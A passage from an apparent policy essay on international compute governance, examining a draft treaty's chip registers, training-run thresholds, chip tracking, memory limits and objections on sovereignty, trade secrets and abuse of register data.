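The most ambitious register is in a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks, would lead to human extinction. The treaty is meant to halt progress towards it until it is safe, perhaps for decades. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The contractor's run would be 120 times the legal limit.

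Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. It would send an international technical body a register of each cluster's location, the type, number and serial numbers of its chips, and how they were connected. The country would then update this register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or worked together on a job. The last test would cover DiLoCo runs over slower connections.

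Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The threshold in BIS's November rule is about 47 times as high. Scher and colleagues think authorities could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips without much difficulty, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find.

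The United States and China would lead as the first members of an executive council, which could take new decisions only by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. A training run that needed approval could begin only once inspectors from both countries were at the site and had agreed in writing. These rules would reassure two governments that don't trust each other, but a dispute between them could block a harmless project in a third country.

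Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this treaty, and propose building up to it in stages. A government that doesn't share their fears could adopt the register without the ban. It could also set the threshold at, say, 1,000 chips, which would still cover both of the contractor's clouds and leave inspectors with far fewer small sites to find.

### Looking beyond the size of a cluster

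*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, by Robi Rahman, finds that developers could avoid rules based only on cluster size by spreading training across smaller clusters. He recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing, and limits on memory as well as computing speed. The draft treaty contains versions of all four.

Scher and colleagues propose tracking processors and their high-speed memory from the factory through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. Few factories can make these parts, so an authority could compare the number produced with the number registered. A developer that spread 10,000 chips across many small sites would still have to acquire them all, and this comparison could reveal that some were unregistered.

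Financial records provide a second way to count chips. Distributors know who paid, even if the buyer has divided the chips among several buildings. An investigator can add up purchases by related companies and compare the total with the register. This works best when countries share the records, because a company can buy chips in one country, pay from another and install them in a third.

Whistleblowers can report facts that don't appear in invoices, such as what the machines are used for. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to leading AI research, and propose giving them protected ways to report violations. An international scheme would have to protect an engineer in country B who reported a client in country A, which B's employment law may not do.

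If the treaty measured only speed, a group of slow chips with plenty of memory could hold a large model and stay off the register. The treaty addresses this by also limiting an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Each site in a DiLoCo run has to store gradients and the optimiser's running totals as well as its copy of the model, which by a common rule of thumb takes 16 bytes per parameter. The contractor's model, with 1 trillion parameters, would therefore need about 16,000 gigabytes at each site, more than ten times the limit.

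### Objections to joint supervision

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025) that general rules for AI mistakenly treat it as a separate technology. He sees AI as a set of applications built from computers, networks, data and software, so he thinks governing it in general would require control over computing in general, which he considers unrealistic. He would rather have governments deal with particular applications and the problems they cause.

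Training a leading model, however, takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make, so a register that started at 1,000 chips would exempt almost every computer owner. This answer becomes less convincing as the threshold falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep up, their 16-chip limit would have to fall below two chips within two years, and they accept that ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous. They propose restricting research into better algorithms too, which is close to the kind of control Mueller warns about. His objection therefore applies strongly to a long-term ban, but much less to supervising the few largest runs.

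Governments may also object on grounds of sovereignty, since the draft treaty would let foreign inspectors into data centres and give most countries no vote on the council at first. Scher and colleagues point out that international inspectors already monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it isn't a party to the main nuclear treaty. But the agency's board has members from every region, which makes its inspections easier to accept than ones approved by two rival powers. Under a less ambitious agreement, each country could inspect its own data centres and let officials from several others review its inspections.

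Developers have reason to worry about trade secrets. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, the treaty would require them to disclose all their training code and data. Inspectors could examine these under supervision but couldn't take storage devices away, and the site would log what they looked at. These rules would make copying harder, but inspectors could still remember useful ideas. Sharing only company numbers, chip counts and dates would reveal much less. Because chip orders can still reveal a developer's plans, the agreement would have to limit who could see the information and what they could use it for.

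Whoever controlled a complete register would also know where every large AI cluster in the world is. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse such powers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. That reply is convincing only to someone who shares their forecast, and it leaves open who would restrain the two governments on the council.

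One way to limit the danger is to keep the registers separate. Each country would hold its own, answer specific questions from the others and publish how many questions it received. No single government would then have the complete list. The authority in country D could still ask whether the contractor was renting chips in country C, but only if it already knew enough to ask that question.
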